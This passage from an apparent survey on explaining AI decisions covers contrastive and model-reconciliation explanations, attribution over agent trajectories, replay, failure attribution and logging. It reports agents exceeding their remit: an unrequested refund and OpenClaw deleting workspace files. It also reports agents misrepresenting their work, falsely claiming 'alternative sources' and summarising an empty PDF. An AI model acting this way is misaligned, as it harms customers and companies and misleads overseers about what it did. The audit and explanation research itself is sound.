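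Krarup and colleagues also studied what people ask. Fifteen participants watched videos of three plans and asked 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why". The researchers classified 151 of the 168, or 90%, as contrastive questions that their method could handle. That figure depends partly on their classification, because almost half of the 151 had the form "Why is action A used in the plan, rather than not being used?", which fits nearly any "why" question about an action. The clearest cases of contrast are the 35 questions about why the plan used one action rather than a particular other one. The study is better evidence that people ask "why" far more often than "how" or "what" once they know how a task works.

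### Correcting the user's picture of the task

Showing that one plan takes less time than another convinces only someone who accepts the time estimates. Suppose the clinic's manager knows from driving it herself that the trip from the depot to the clinic takes 8 minutes over the bridge, but doesn't know that the bridge closed this morning. She calculates that going to the clinic, then the school, then the bakery takes 28 minutes, which is less than the 30 minutes for the planner's route. If the software tells her that her route takes 40 minutes, she will probably conclude that the software is broken.

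Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, argue that explanations should start from the differences between the planner's model of the task and the user's. They call an explanation based only on the planner's own model a "soliloquy". In *model reconciliation*, the planner looks for the smallest correction to the user's model that makes the plan the best one under that model.

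Let R be the planner's task model, H the user's picture of the task, and π the plan. Write C(π, M) for the cost of π according to a model M, and C\*(M) for the cost of the best plan according to M. The user needs an explanation when

C(π, R) = C\*(R), but C(π, H) > C\*(H).

The plan is the best one in the planner's model R but not in the user's model H. The van's plan costs 30 in both models, which is the lowest cost in the planner's model, but the best route in the manager's model costs 28. An explanation is a set of corrections that bring H closer to R. It is *complete* if the plan is the best one in the corrected model H′, so that C(π, H′) = C\*(H′). The shortest complete explanation is *minimally complete*.

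Here the explanation is one fact, that the bridge is closed. With the bridge closed, the drive from the depot to the clinic takes 20 minutes, the manager's route takes 40, and the planner's route, at 30, is the best available. She may also underestimate how long the driver spends at each stop, but the explanation leaves this out because correcting it would add the same time to every route. The software finds such explanations by trying sets of corrections and planning again after each set, until the planner's route comes out best.

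Chakraborti and colleagues use a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Its plan is to pick up a block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down. The user doesn't know three things: that moving requires a tucked arm, that it requires a lowered torso, and that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Telling her the first is enough, because she can then see why the robot tucks its arm.

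That explanation could later stop satisfying her. If she learns that moving requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking lowers it, she will think the plan is missing a step. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if nothing else the user might learn about the planner's model can invalidate it. For Fetch, a monotonic explanation would also mention that tucking lowers the torso, so it would be longer.

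The 2017 method assumed that the planner knows the user's picture of the task and that the user can plan as well as the planner does. Both assumptions are unrealistic, and later researchers worked especially on loosening the first. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, review this work and distinguish the case of a user who has all the facts but can't work through the consequences. She needs help with the reasoning, perhaps through a simplified version of the problem, rather than corrections to her facts. They also report that people valued some minimal explanations more than others that were equally short, so counting corrections isn't enough to find the best one. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) keeps the basic definition and treats explanation as a search through what the software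 could tell the user.

The definition also moves the user's picture towards the planner's, which makes sense only if the planner is right. Fox and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle whose own model was wrong. At time 215 in its mission, the vehicle observed that it could not pass between two waypoints, a connection its plan relied on at time 401. The software had kept a list of the facts the plan depended on, so it could immediately explain why the vehicle needed a new plan. Similarly, if the clinic's manager had just driven over the reopened bridge, the van's planner would need correcting. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this by letting the user dispute a correction.

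The corrections may include the planner's goal, so the software could tell the manager that the planner minimises driving time and gives clinics no priority. She would then understand the plan, but she could still think it was a bad one because she disagreed with that goal.

### A test with belief-desire-intention agents

Belief-desire-intention agents, which store their goals and beliefs explicitly, can answer contrastive questions without planning again. In the coffee example, the question is why the agent used its own card rather than a colleague's, and Winikoff uses it to cut the full explanation from six factors to two. He leaves out everything that led the agent to choose kitchen coffee, because using either card would have been a step towards it. The two remaining factors are that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

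The filter works less well when the two options diverge early. If someone asks why the agent got its card rather than going to the shop, Winikoff's definitions keep all six factors in the explanation, including Ann's absence from her office. Lipton's rule would exclude her absence, because it doesn't distinguish the kitchen from the shop.

Winikoff tested how much the filter usually shortens explanations by generating 1,000 random goal-plan trees, each with at least 20 nodes, and comparing the full and contrastive explanations for their actions. Once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive one stayed roughly constant as the full one grew.

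In Winikoff's user study, people who read contrastive explanations trusted the system more than people who read full ones, but neither kind raised trust significantly above the level with no explanation. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the rescue drone, the figures were 3.67 and 3.17. In two of the six scenarios, the contrastive group was also more confident that the system had done the right thing, and in one scenario it reported understanding the system better. The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the explanations' quality or level of detail.

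Winikoff showed people contrastive and full explanations side by side. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one explained why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula rather than by tossing it. It therefore left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which participants who had never thought of tossing it may have wanted to know.

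This is modest evidence that contrastive explanations increase trust, because each group had only about 35 people and the study ran many separate tests, some of which only just reached significance (p = 0.042 for trust in the drone). The pancake result supports letting users name the foil instead of having the software guess it. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* instead proposes using the choice the user would have made as the foil.

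### Learned policies

An agent trained by reinforcement learning may have no task model to add a constraint to, but many such agents estimate *action values*. An action's value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and then acts as usual, with later rewards typically counting for less. Comparing two action values is a little like making a planner take the user's alternative and plan again.

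Suppose a delivery robot takes a path through a park, with an estimated value of 10, instead of the main road, with an estimated value of 8. "Because 10 is more than 8" is a contrastive explanation, but a poor one. A better one is possible if the designers built the reward out of separate parts and the agent learned a value for each. Chakraborti and colleagues' 2020 survey and *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) both mention work of this kind, which Juozapaitis and colleagues called *reward decomposition*.

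| Part of the reward | Park path | Main road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt delivery | 14 | 18 | −4 |
| Collisions | −1 | −8 | +7 |
| Battery use | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | +2 |

The robot took the path because the lower risk of collision outweighed a later delivery and a little more battery use. The user can disagree with that trade-off or doubt one of the estimates. If the main road has been closed to cars all week, the −8 is probably wrong, and it would be useful to explain how the model predicted it.

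The table explains the choice only if the robot acts on the total. If engineers fitted the separate values after training, to a robot that picks its actions in some other way, the table may be plausible without explaining the choice. The undoing problem also applies here. If the robot could take one step onto the main road and turn back, the values of the two first steps would differ only by the value lost on the wasted step, even if the main road were very dangerous, so a useful comparison has to be between whole routes.

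Researchers working with agents that play video games often used saliency maps instead. Atrey and colleagues reviewed how 11 papers had used them and found 46 claims about agents. Forty of these proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, beyond saying where it was "looking". Only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

They then ran their own experiments, using versions of two Atari games in which they could move objects. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a well-known explanation of skilled play is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the bricks. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which seemed to support this explanation. But when the researchers moved the whole pattern of bricks sideways, the bright patch did not reliably follow the tunnel, and its brightness depended heavily on where the tunnel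 was on the screen.

In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. When the researchers changed the displayed score in four ways, the agent collected different amounts of reward each time, often because it died early, but the saliency patterns stayed much the same. So the score affected the agent's play, but the maps couldn't show how. The researchers also tested whether enemies became more salient as they approached, and found almost no evidence of this in recorded play or when they moved the enemies themselves.

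Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them. That seems right, though the Breakout experiment measured the brightness of the map, not the movements of the paddle. It therefore undermines the evidence that the agent aims at tunnels but doesn't quite rule it out. Testing the claim would require moving the tunnel and seeing whether the agent sends the ball to the new place. The experiments also covered only two games and one training method.

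### Three senses of "considered"

When a user asks "why not B?", she often assumes that the system considered B and rejected it. That could mean three things.

| Sense | Question | A case where the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Could the system have done B in that situation? | The coffee agent could not get coffee from Ann, who was out. |
| Represented | Was B among the options the system could choose from? | The lender's software has no output for "offer a smaller loan". |
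| Compared | Did the system evaluate B against A before acting? | A simple route program never added up the clinic-first route. |

A system may represent an option that isn't available, like coffee from Ann's office, or fail to represent one that is. The lender could offer a smaller loan if its staff chose to, and Uber's car was mechanically able to brake hard just to soften the collision, but neither system had a rule that led to that action. Miller gives the example of an imaginary program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. If someone asks why it didn't label an eight-legged animal an octopus, the answer should be that it has no such label. Comparing the features of spiders and octopuses would be misleading.

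The third sense is the easiest to get wrong. The clinic's manager learned that her route would take 10 minutes longer, but the software worked that out after she asked. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of answer can't directly address questions about the planning process, because it doesn't depend on which planner produced the plan. Suppose the van uses a crude program that always picks the nearest remaining stop, and this produces the same route, from the bakery to the school to the clinic. At the depot, the program compared only the driving times to the bakery (10 minutes), the school (15) and the clinic (20). It never added up the time for a whole route. The extra 10 minutes on the clinic-first route is therefore a good justification for the program's choice, but not the reason the program made it.

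The two explanations make different predictions. If a new road cut the drive from the depot to the school from 15 minutes to 9, the crude program would go to the school first and take 37 minutes, while a planner that compared whole routes would keep the old route, which still takes 30. An investigator can find out which explanation is right by reading the code, checking a log of the search, or testing the system with different roads.

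Learned policies rarely come with a readable list of options. A game-playing network typically scores every button it could press, so in a limited sense it compares them all many times a second. But an action such as "aim at the tunnel" doesn't correspond to any single button. Similarly, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, but an action such as "pass this case to a specialist" consists of many pieces, and the model may never score the action as a whole.

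One way to find the alternatives is to run the model again from the same point and see what else it does. Suppose the support agent that sent a customer a 40-step troubleshooting guide is run 100 more times from the same situation. It sends the guide 83 times, asks the customer a question 14 times and passes her to a specialist 3 times. Someone has to decide which differently worded replies count as the same action. These counts show that the agent could have taken the other two actions, and roughly how likely each one was. They can't rule out an action that never appears, because an action with a 3% chance in each run has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 100 runs.

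The runs also don't show that the agent compared anything. A die roll has six possible outcomes and involves no comparison among them, and a network could produce the 83, 14 and 3 split through a process that took no account of the merits of calling a specialist. Sampling is good evidence that an option was available, weaker evidence that the network represented it as an option, and almost no evidence that the network compared it with the others.

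A better test of whether the agent compares its options is to change how good the alternative is. The researcher could add a note to the agent's instructions that a specialist is free to take the case now, leave everything else the same, and run it another 100 times. If the agent passes the customer on in 40 runs instead of 3, its choice depends on something about that option. But mentioning specialists in the note might be enough to make the agent bring them up more often, much as naming C-4 may have changed GPT-4's behaviour in the translation example. So the researcher needs a third set of runs, with a note that all the specialists are on leave. If the agent passes the customer on as often as in the second set, it is responding to the mention of specialists and not to whether one could help.

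## Context and history in multi-step agents

The last section proposed running a support agent 100 more times from the same situation. An agent's situation includes everything that has happened since the task began, and sometimes what happened in earlier tasks, whereas the situation for a lender's software is a form with a dozen fields.

A *language-model agent* is a language model together with software that runs it in a loop. The software assembles a text, the *context*, from the operator's instructions, a list of tools, any notes it has retrieved from memory, and the conversation so far. The model then continues the text. If the continuation includes a tool call, such as an order lookup, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a final reply or the software reaches its step limit.

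The ordered record of one run is a *trajectory*. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks about a delayed parcel and gets a refund she didn't ask for. With some invented details, the run might go like this.

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Instructions; the customer's question |
| 1 | Search memory for similar cases | A note that past customers rated refunds highly |
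| 2 | Look up the order | $60, in transit, two days late |
| 3 | Write a plan to refund the order | – |
| 4 | Call the refund tool | Refund complete |
| 5 | Tell the customer | – |

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write a trajectory as (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T), where s is the agent's state at each step, a is its action and o is the resulting observation. No tool failed in this run and the customer is probably pleased, but the company would still want to know why its agent gave the customer $60 in response to a question.

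### Isn't it only next-token prediction?

A sceptic might say the trajectory is irrelevant. Each of the agent's actions is a string of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and the model predicts them one at a time. On this view, explaining the model's predictions would explain everything the agent does.

This is partly right. Qian and colleagues themselves describe each action as a draw from the model, given the history up to that point. Unless someone retrains the model during the run, the past can affect its next action only through the text in its context. If the software had left out the note about refunds, the model could not have used it. This makes agents easier to investigate than people in one respect, because an investigator can edit the history in an agent's context and see what it does.

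An explanation of a model's prediction can show which text in the context influenced it, but people often also want to know how that text got there. Suppose an agent wrongly plans a refund, and importance weights attribute the plan to a note in its context. The note was there because the agent saved it after an earlier case and the memory search ranked it first today. The company could fix the problem by deleting the note or adjusting the search, without changing the model.

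The software also determines what the model's output does. A request for a $60 refund is only text until a program executes it. If the company's software held refunds for approval, the same text would put an entry in a manager's queue. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) relied on this kind of difference in *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)*, when they tested OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that people run on their own computers. For tasks that needed a login, they had the agent describe the intended operation in a file instead of carrying it out.

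Explaining each token of an action separately doesn't explain why the agent took the action. If an agent decides at step 3 to issue a refund and writes the refund call at step 4, its context at step 4 already contains a plan to refund. The model therefore gives every token of the call a probability near 1, and the best explanation of each token is that it follows from the plan. An investigator has to compare steps to find that the agent made the decision at step 3.

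As with the lender's cut-off, the sceptic can add the memory, the search and the refund software to the explanation, but the result then explains the whole system, not just the model.

### Reading the trace

Chaduvula and colleagues set out to compare explanations of single predictions with explanations of whole runs. They began with a task that suits the older, single-prediction methods, deciding from the text of a job advert whether the job was in IT. They altered the adverts slightly and checked whether SHAP and similar methods still ranked the words in the same order of importance. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.86 for a simple model based on word counts but only 0.61 for a small neural network. Stable rankings can still be wrong, since a method can make the same mistake every time.

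The agent experiments used 50 airline customer-service tasks from the TAU-bench benchmark, in which an agent running on OpenAI's o4-mini searches for, rebooks and cancels flights. GPT-5 read the trace of each run without seeing whether the run had succeeded, and flagged violations of six rules, such as choosing suitable tools and tracking the task's state consistently. An agent would break the state-tracking rule if, for example, it kept treating a flight as booked after cancelling it.

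GPT-5 flagged inconsistent state tracking in 53% of the failed runs and 19% of the successful ones. Of the runs with this flag, 38% succeeded, compared with 74% of those without it. The paper describes this as a 49% fall in the chance of success, which is a relative figure; the absolute difference is 36 percentage points. The paper also reports that 28 of the 50 runs succeeded, but its percentages fit only 31 successes and 19 failures.

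| | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| State tracking flagged | 10 | 6 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 25 |

With numbers this small, the result is suggestive at best. If the flag were unrelated to success, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 3% of samples (Fisher's exact test), and checking six rules made it more likely that at least one would show such a gap by chance.

The results are also correlations. Losing track may have caused the failures, or difficult tasks may have caused both. GPT-5 may also be more likely to report inconsistencies in a run that is visibly going badly. Another of the six flags, for incorrect use of tools, was more common in successful runs than in failed ones (45% against 32%), but this presumably doesn't mean that misusing tools helps. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that this flag picks up minor errors that agents recover from.

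We can learn very little from the paper's second benchmark, AssistantBench. It has 33 tasks that require finding information on the web, and the agent succeeded at two of them. That is 6%, although the paper gives the accuracy as 17.39%, possibly because the benchmark awards partial credit. GPT-5 flagged a poor choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success, and the paper interprets this kind of mistake as decisive. But if 15 of the 33 runs had been flagged at random, there would still be about a 29% chance that neither success was flagged.

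The paper concludes that attribution methods such as SHAP can't reliably diagnose an agent's failures, but it didn't apply them to the agent's own steps. The researchers trained a small model to predict success from the six flags and ran SHAP on that model. SHAP ranked failure to follow the user's intent as the most important flag, with state tracking second. As the paper acknowledges, this shows which flags predict success across many runs but not what went wrong in any particular one. A developer does need the trace to learn that, but the experiment doesn't show that attribution can't work on traces, and Qian and colleagues have a method that applies it to them.

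### Scoring the parts of the history

Qian and colleagues start with an action the agent has already taken and reveal the history to the model one component at a time. A component is one observation or one earlier action. After each, they compute the log-probability that the model would now take that action. If C₁, …, Cᵢ are the components so far and a is the action, the score of component i is

gᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁).

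A high score means the component's arrival made the action much more likely. The table gives an example for the refund, using made-up probabilities.

| Component revealed | Probability of the refund call | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1% | – |
| Customer's question | 2% | 0.69 |
| Note from memory | 32% | 2.77 |
| Order record | 40% | 0.22 |
| Plan to refund | 99% | 0.91 |

The note gets by far the highest score. The logarithm makes the score depend on ratios, so the customer's question scores 0.69 for raising the probability by one percentage point, while the plan scores only 0.91 for raising it by 59. Qian and colleagues say that other measures could replace the log-probability, and ranking by percentage points would put the plan first.

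Credit also depends on the order in which items arrive. If the plan repeats information from the note, the note gets most of the credit because it came first. That seems reasonable for a history, where earlier events can cause later ones but not the reverse.

Next, the method searches the highest-scoring components for the sentences responsible. It scores each sentence by adding two differences. The first is how much the action's log-probability falls when the sentence is removed, and the second is the log-probability given that sentence alone minus the log-probability given the full context. The full-context term cancels, so the score equals the action's log-probability given only the sentence minus its log-probability given everything except the sentence.

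In one test, the agent was a family financial assistant instructed to be extremely frugal. A user had ignored its advice and bought an expensive gaming laptop, then reported a month later that the laptop had helped them earn $800. When the user asked about a $1,000 ergonomic chair, the agent recommended buying it. The user's report about the laptop scored highest of all the components, and the sentence about earning $800 scored highest within it. The agent had apparently generalised from one lucky purchase to a different kind of purchase.

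In another test, the agent searched for a research report, couldn't find it, and wrote a training manual anyway, claiming to have used "alternative sources". The attribution scores contradicted this claim by pointing to the user's own request, which had described the report's findings in some detail.

The researchers tested the method on eight trajectories, all from Llama-3.1-70B. They designed seven and took the eighth from an existing benchmark. Five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had marked. The method's top sentence was among them 94% of the time. This agreement is high, but it only shows that the method matches what people expected in cases built around a fairly conspicuous cause. The method also needs the model's probability for a given text, which companies that sell access to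 a model often don't provide.

### Different questions about one action

The refund table simplifies the refund call to a single choice. A real call would also need the order number and perhaps the amount. The model wouldn't have these until it looked up the order, so the order record would get a high score for supplying them, even if the record had no influence on whether the model gave a refund.

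*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, September 2026) makes the auditor's question part of the input. In its example, an airline agent cancels a reservation. If the auditor asks which policy the cancellation rests on, the source is a passage about the number of passengers. If the auditor asks where the reservation number came from, the source is the customer's request. A single ranking of important components would mix these two sources.

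The method turns the question into a foil for the agent's action. For the question about the reservation number, the foil is going ahead without committing to that number. A small open model then compares the real action with the foil. The method measures how sensitive the model's preference is to each part of the history, giving more weight to parts relevant to the question. Three small models do this separately. If they identify different sources, another language model chooses among their top candidates.

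Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 questions about actions in simulated runs. Each question is about the policy behind an action, the origin of a value in it, the spread of a failure, or the source of unsafe behaviour. On 1,041 held-out questions, the method identified the right source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large commercial models that read the whole trajectory, scored 60.4%.

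Another test measured whether the method's ranking depends on the question. It kept the run and the action the same, swapped in a question about a different relation, and scored the ranking by how high it placed the original question's source. On a scale where 1 means always first, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.36. A vague question that asked only for the source of the action gave 0.51.

The small models are not the agent, though, and Liu and colleagues distinguish their task from finding causes inside the acting model. If their method identifies a policy passage, that passage is the basis for the cancellation as far as a careful reader can tell from the visible record. The agent might still have cancelled the reservation without it. That may not matter to an auditor who wants to know where a number came from, but a developer about to rewrite the policy would need to know whether the agent's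 behaviour depends on that passage.

### Running the history again

An investigator can test whether an agent's action depended on something by changing that thing and running the agent again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that does this for single steps. The software restores the exact context the agent had at a chosen step, has the model sample that step again, and lets the run continue to the end. It repeats this many times and compares the results with the original outcome.

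Suppose the company does this for every step of the refund run and finds that the agent makes the same memory search and order lookup every time, plans a refund in 40% of runs, and nearly always carries out its plan.

| Step redrawn | Runs that end in a refund | Change from the actual run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search memory | 40% | −60 points |
| 2. Look up the order | 40% | −60 points |
| 3. Write the plan | 40% | −60 points |
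| 4. Call the refund tool | 99% | −1 point |
| 5. Tell the customer | 100% | 0 |

Redrawing step 1 or step 2 has about as much effect as redrawing the plan at step 3, because the agent then redoes every later step, including the plan. The first two steps themselves matter less than the plan, since the agent does the same thing at them every time. Shah's *point-of-commitment* rule therefore selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval excluding zero. Here the rule selects the plan, because redrawing any later step hardly ever saves the company its $60.

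The rule's result can depend on how many times someone reruns the agent. A one-point effect at step 4 would be indistinguishable from zero with 50 reruns but clearly detectable with several thousand, and then, under the rule, the fault would lie with the refund call instead of the plan. The rule should probably also require a minimum effect size.

Redrawing a step shows where the agent committed to a course of action but not why. To find out why, the investigator has to change the information the agent had. Shah's software can replace an observation, edit the context, force a particular action or switch to another model. If the company replaced the note about refunds with a neutral one and the share of runs ending in a refund fell from 40% to 3%, it would have good evidence that the note was a cause. The investigator could use Qian and colleagues' scores to choose which component to replace,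 then replay the run to test whether that component mattered.

Some failures happen only when an agent makes two mistakes. Suppose an agent issues a refund only if it misreads the company's policy at one step and skips an approval check at another, and each mistake has a 30% chance of happening when its step is redrawn. Redrawing either step while keeping the other mistake in place prevents 70% of the refunds. Redrawing both steps lowers the refund rate from 100% to 9%, a difference of 91 points. The two separate effects add up to 140 points, which is more than the whole difference to be explained.

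Shah uses Shapley values to divide the credit between the two mistakes. Starting with both steps redrawn, whichever mistake is restored first raises the refund rate from 9% to 30%, and the other then raises it to 100%. Averaged over the two orders, each mistake accounts for 45.5 points. Shah tested the software on an artificial process with the same 91-point total, and it gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step about zero.

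The paper's only validation is that test and another with a single decisive step. Both used small simulated processes whose causes Shah had planted. This is a sensible first check, which plenty of attribution methods never get, but it shows only that the software calculates correctly when its assumptions hold. Real agents are harder to rerun. Models on a provider's servers can give different outputs for the same input, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because the arithmetic depends slightly on what else the server is processing. Shah therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the original action instead of assuming that it will. Replaying tool calls is also difficult, since a company can't issue 50 real refunds to study one. Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools, and the paper doesn't cover tools with real side effects.

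*CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, proposes a replay that separately changes the model, the written procedures and prompt, and the tools. It warns against blaming a change in procedures just because a failure came soon after it. If the replay can't isolate one cause, the developers record several causes or "unknown". This seems wise because a team that wrongly blames the model may retrain it to work around a broken tool.

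### Which step ruined the run?

When a run fails, developers usually want to know which step to fix. The standard benchmark for methods that find this step is *Who&When* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which contains 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Software assembled the team automatically in 126 of these runs, and the system was hand-crafted in the other 58. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines the *decisive error* as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

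When an agent fails, the step that looks worst is often not the one that caused the failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. The steps it then takes to recover look worse than the click itself. The paper's method gives each step a suspicion score, uses a model's attention patterns to estimate which earlier steps each later one drew on, and passes some of the suspicion back to those earlier steps.

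*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to draw a graph of how each part of a run used the results of earlier parts. A second model works backwards through the graph, and blames an earlier step only if the original log shows that a later step inherited its error. With Anthropic's Opus 5 in both roles, this method found the exact step at fault in 55.2% of the automatically assembled runs and came within three steps in 84%. When the same model just read the log, it found the exact step in 46.4%.

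The table also includes *ReCast* (2026), which trains a model to represent each step so that errors are easier to detect. The figures are the percentage of runs in which a method identified the exact step where the error occurred.

| Method | Automatically assembled | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | 23.8% | 15.5% |
| *ReCast* | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 47.6% | 34.5% |
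| Liao and colleagues | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Bakish and colleagues | 55.2% | 29.3% |

By October 2026, published accuracy had reached at least 55.2% on one part of the benchmark and 34.5% on the other. Shah gives the best figure as about 14%, which was already out of date. The ranking on the hand-crafted runs means little because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested on half of them (29 runs), so a single run changes the score by more than three points. Liu and colleagues designed their method for a different task and didn't adapt it much to this one.

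*Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out a more basic problem with these figures, which is that Who&When defines the decisive step by what would have happened if the agent had acted correctly, but its experts labelled the runs by reading logs. The labels therefore record what the experts thought would have rescued each run. A score of 55% means that a method agrees with the experts about half the time, and finding out how often the experts were right would require replaying the runs. Liao and colleagues' method likewise ends with a "counterfactual verification", in which a model judges whether a repair would have worked, without rerunning anything.

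*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) adds that a method can score well by learning where in a run the labelled step tends to be. It proposes reporting how much a method improves on a guess based on position alone.

Researchers who plant errors know where they are, but planted errors may be too easy to find. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a simple method that compares the words and short strings of characters in each step. On Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark with an error planted in each run, the method found the exact step 90.9% of the time. On 218 natural failures, it was right 27.1% of the time. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, such as the length of the runs, but such a large gap suggests that planted errors leave traces in the wording that natural ones don't.

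Even a perfect method of this kind would only partly explain an agent's behaviour. A developer who knows that the wrong click came at step 12 still has to find out why the agent clicked there. These methods also wouldn't apply to the refund run, since it didn't fail.

### "Protect the environment"

Hu and colleagues' audit of OpenClaw includes an action that needed explaining. When they gave the agent a single instruction, "Protect the environment", it deleted some of the files in its workspace.

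They suggest two causes that worked together. The agent may have understood "environment" as a programmer might, to mean the set-up on a computer rather than the natural world. It also keeps notes from one task to the next, and after many jobs involving files it may have been inclined to see this as another one. Deleting files would then count as cleaning up.

This explanation is plausible, and much better than a list of importance weights for the word "delete", because it refers to the instruction, the memory and a purpose. But the researchers proposed it after the fact and didn't test it. They do report that the agent usually just gave advice when they asked it to "help me make money" or "make yourself smarter". This is slight evidence that the wording mattered, since a vague instruction wasn't enough to make the agent start deleting things. It is weaker evidence about the role of the memory,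 which may have been much the same each time.

The test would be fairly easy to run. The researchers could restore the workspace and memory to their state before the run, then try two versions of the instruction, "Protect the environment" and "Protect the natural environment", each 50 times with the old memory and 50 times with an empty one. If the ambiguous word was responsible, the deletions should nearly disappear with the clearer instruction, whatever is in the memory. If the memory was responsible, they should disappear when it is empty. If both were necessary, only the original instruction with the old memory should produce many deletions. If even that combination produced deletions in just two of its 50 runs, the action was mostly bad luck, and an explanation that makes it sound inevitable would be misleading.

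Elsewhere in the same audit, the researchers did change the agent's memory. They had asked it to summarise an empty PDF, and it wrote a memo that it said was based on the document. When they stored an instruction in its memory to put honesty ahead of finishing the task, it made false claims like this much less often. The memory can therefore strongly affect what this agent does, which makes the proposed explanation of the deleted files more believable but doesn't establish what the memory contributed in that case.

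### What to record

None of this is possible without the right records. The idea is older than language-model agents. *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (Stoica, Song and colleagues, 2017) called for AI systems to keep detailed records that connect changes in outcomes to the data that caused them. How much an agent's developers need to record depends on what they want to be able to do later.

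| To do this | Keep this |
|---|---|
| Read and label a run | Messages, actions, tool calls with their arguments, and tool results, all in order |
| Score the parts of the history | The exact text the model received at each step, and access to a model that can score it |
| Replay a run from some step | All of the above, plus the model version and settings, the tool definitions, the memory and files as they were before that step, and safe substitutes for the tools |
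| Tell a bad model from a bad prompt or tool | All of the above, plus a history of changes to the prompts, procedures and tools |

Hu and colleagues recorded the messages, actions, tool calls and results of every run, along with the model's name and settings. This is more than many users of such agents will have, and it is enough to see what OpenClaw deleted and when. Replaying the run would also require a copy of the memory and workspace from before the agent started, because the message log may not be enough to reconstruct deleted files.

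Developers can also easily record the wrong text. Agents on long tasks often run out of room in their context, so the software replaces older messages with a summary. Suppose a customer says at step 3 that she doesn't want a refund, the summary leaves this out, and the agent refunds her at step 80. Someone reading a log of the full conversation might conclude that the agent ignored her. They would need a log of what the model received at step 80 to see that her request was missing and that the developers should fix the summariser.

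Tool results need similar treatment. *CARE* calls for the results the tools actually returned, so that an investigator needn't rely on the agent's account of them. In the case of the empty PDF, the agent reported that it had read the document successfully, and someone who saw only its messages might have believed it.

Chaduvula and colleagues propose bundling such records with the explanation. Their "minimal explanation packet" contains the explanation, the evidence and context it relies on, and some sign of whether to trust it, such as the result of a replay. In the refund example, the packet might contain one sentence attributing the refund to the note from memory, a copy of the note and the plan, and the share of runs that ended in a refund with and without the note.

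These records take up space. They may also contain customers' addresses, emails and complaints, which is why Liu and colleagues recommend restricting access and keeping no more data than necessary. A company that deletes its logs after a week to protect privacy cannot replay a run that someone complains about a month later. It could keep full records only for actions that are hard to undo, such as refunds and deletions, but it would have to choose those actions before knowing which ones people would ask about.

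## Stated reasons and competing explanations of an agent's action

An agent's records often contain the model's own account of why it acted, which a lender's software never produces. A *reasoning model* writes a *chain of thought*, a passage of working, before it gives an answer or calls a tool. Developers can also stop the agent at any point and ask it to explain itself. Reading either kind of account takes a few minutes, while replaying a run properly can take thousands of calls to the model, so it would be useful to know when to believe the account.

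A stated reason is *faithful* if it names what caused the action. A reason can be plausible, and even true, without being faithful. The woman in Davidson's example really is fond of her rich aunt, but if she visited the hospital for the sake of the house, "I'm fond of her" is an unfaithful explanation of the visit.

An agent's account of its action can go wrong by citing something that made no difference or by omitting something that did. Suppose the agent that refunded a $60 order wrote beforehand that it was doing so because the parcel was late. In replays, the agent plans a refund in 40% of runs whether the parcel is late or on time, but in only 3% of runs without the note saying that past customers liked refunds. The account is wrong in both ways, even though the parcel was late.

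### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

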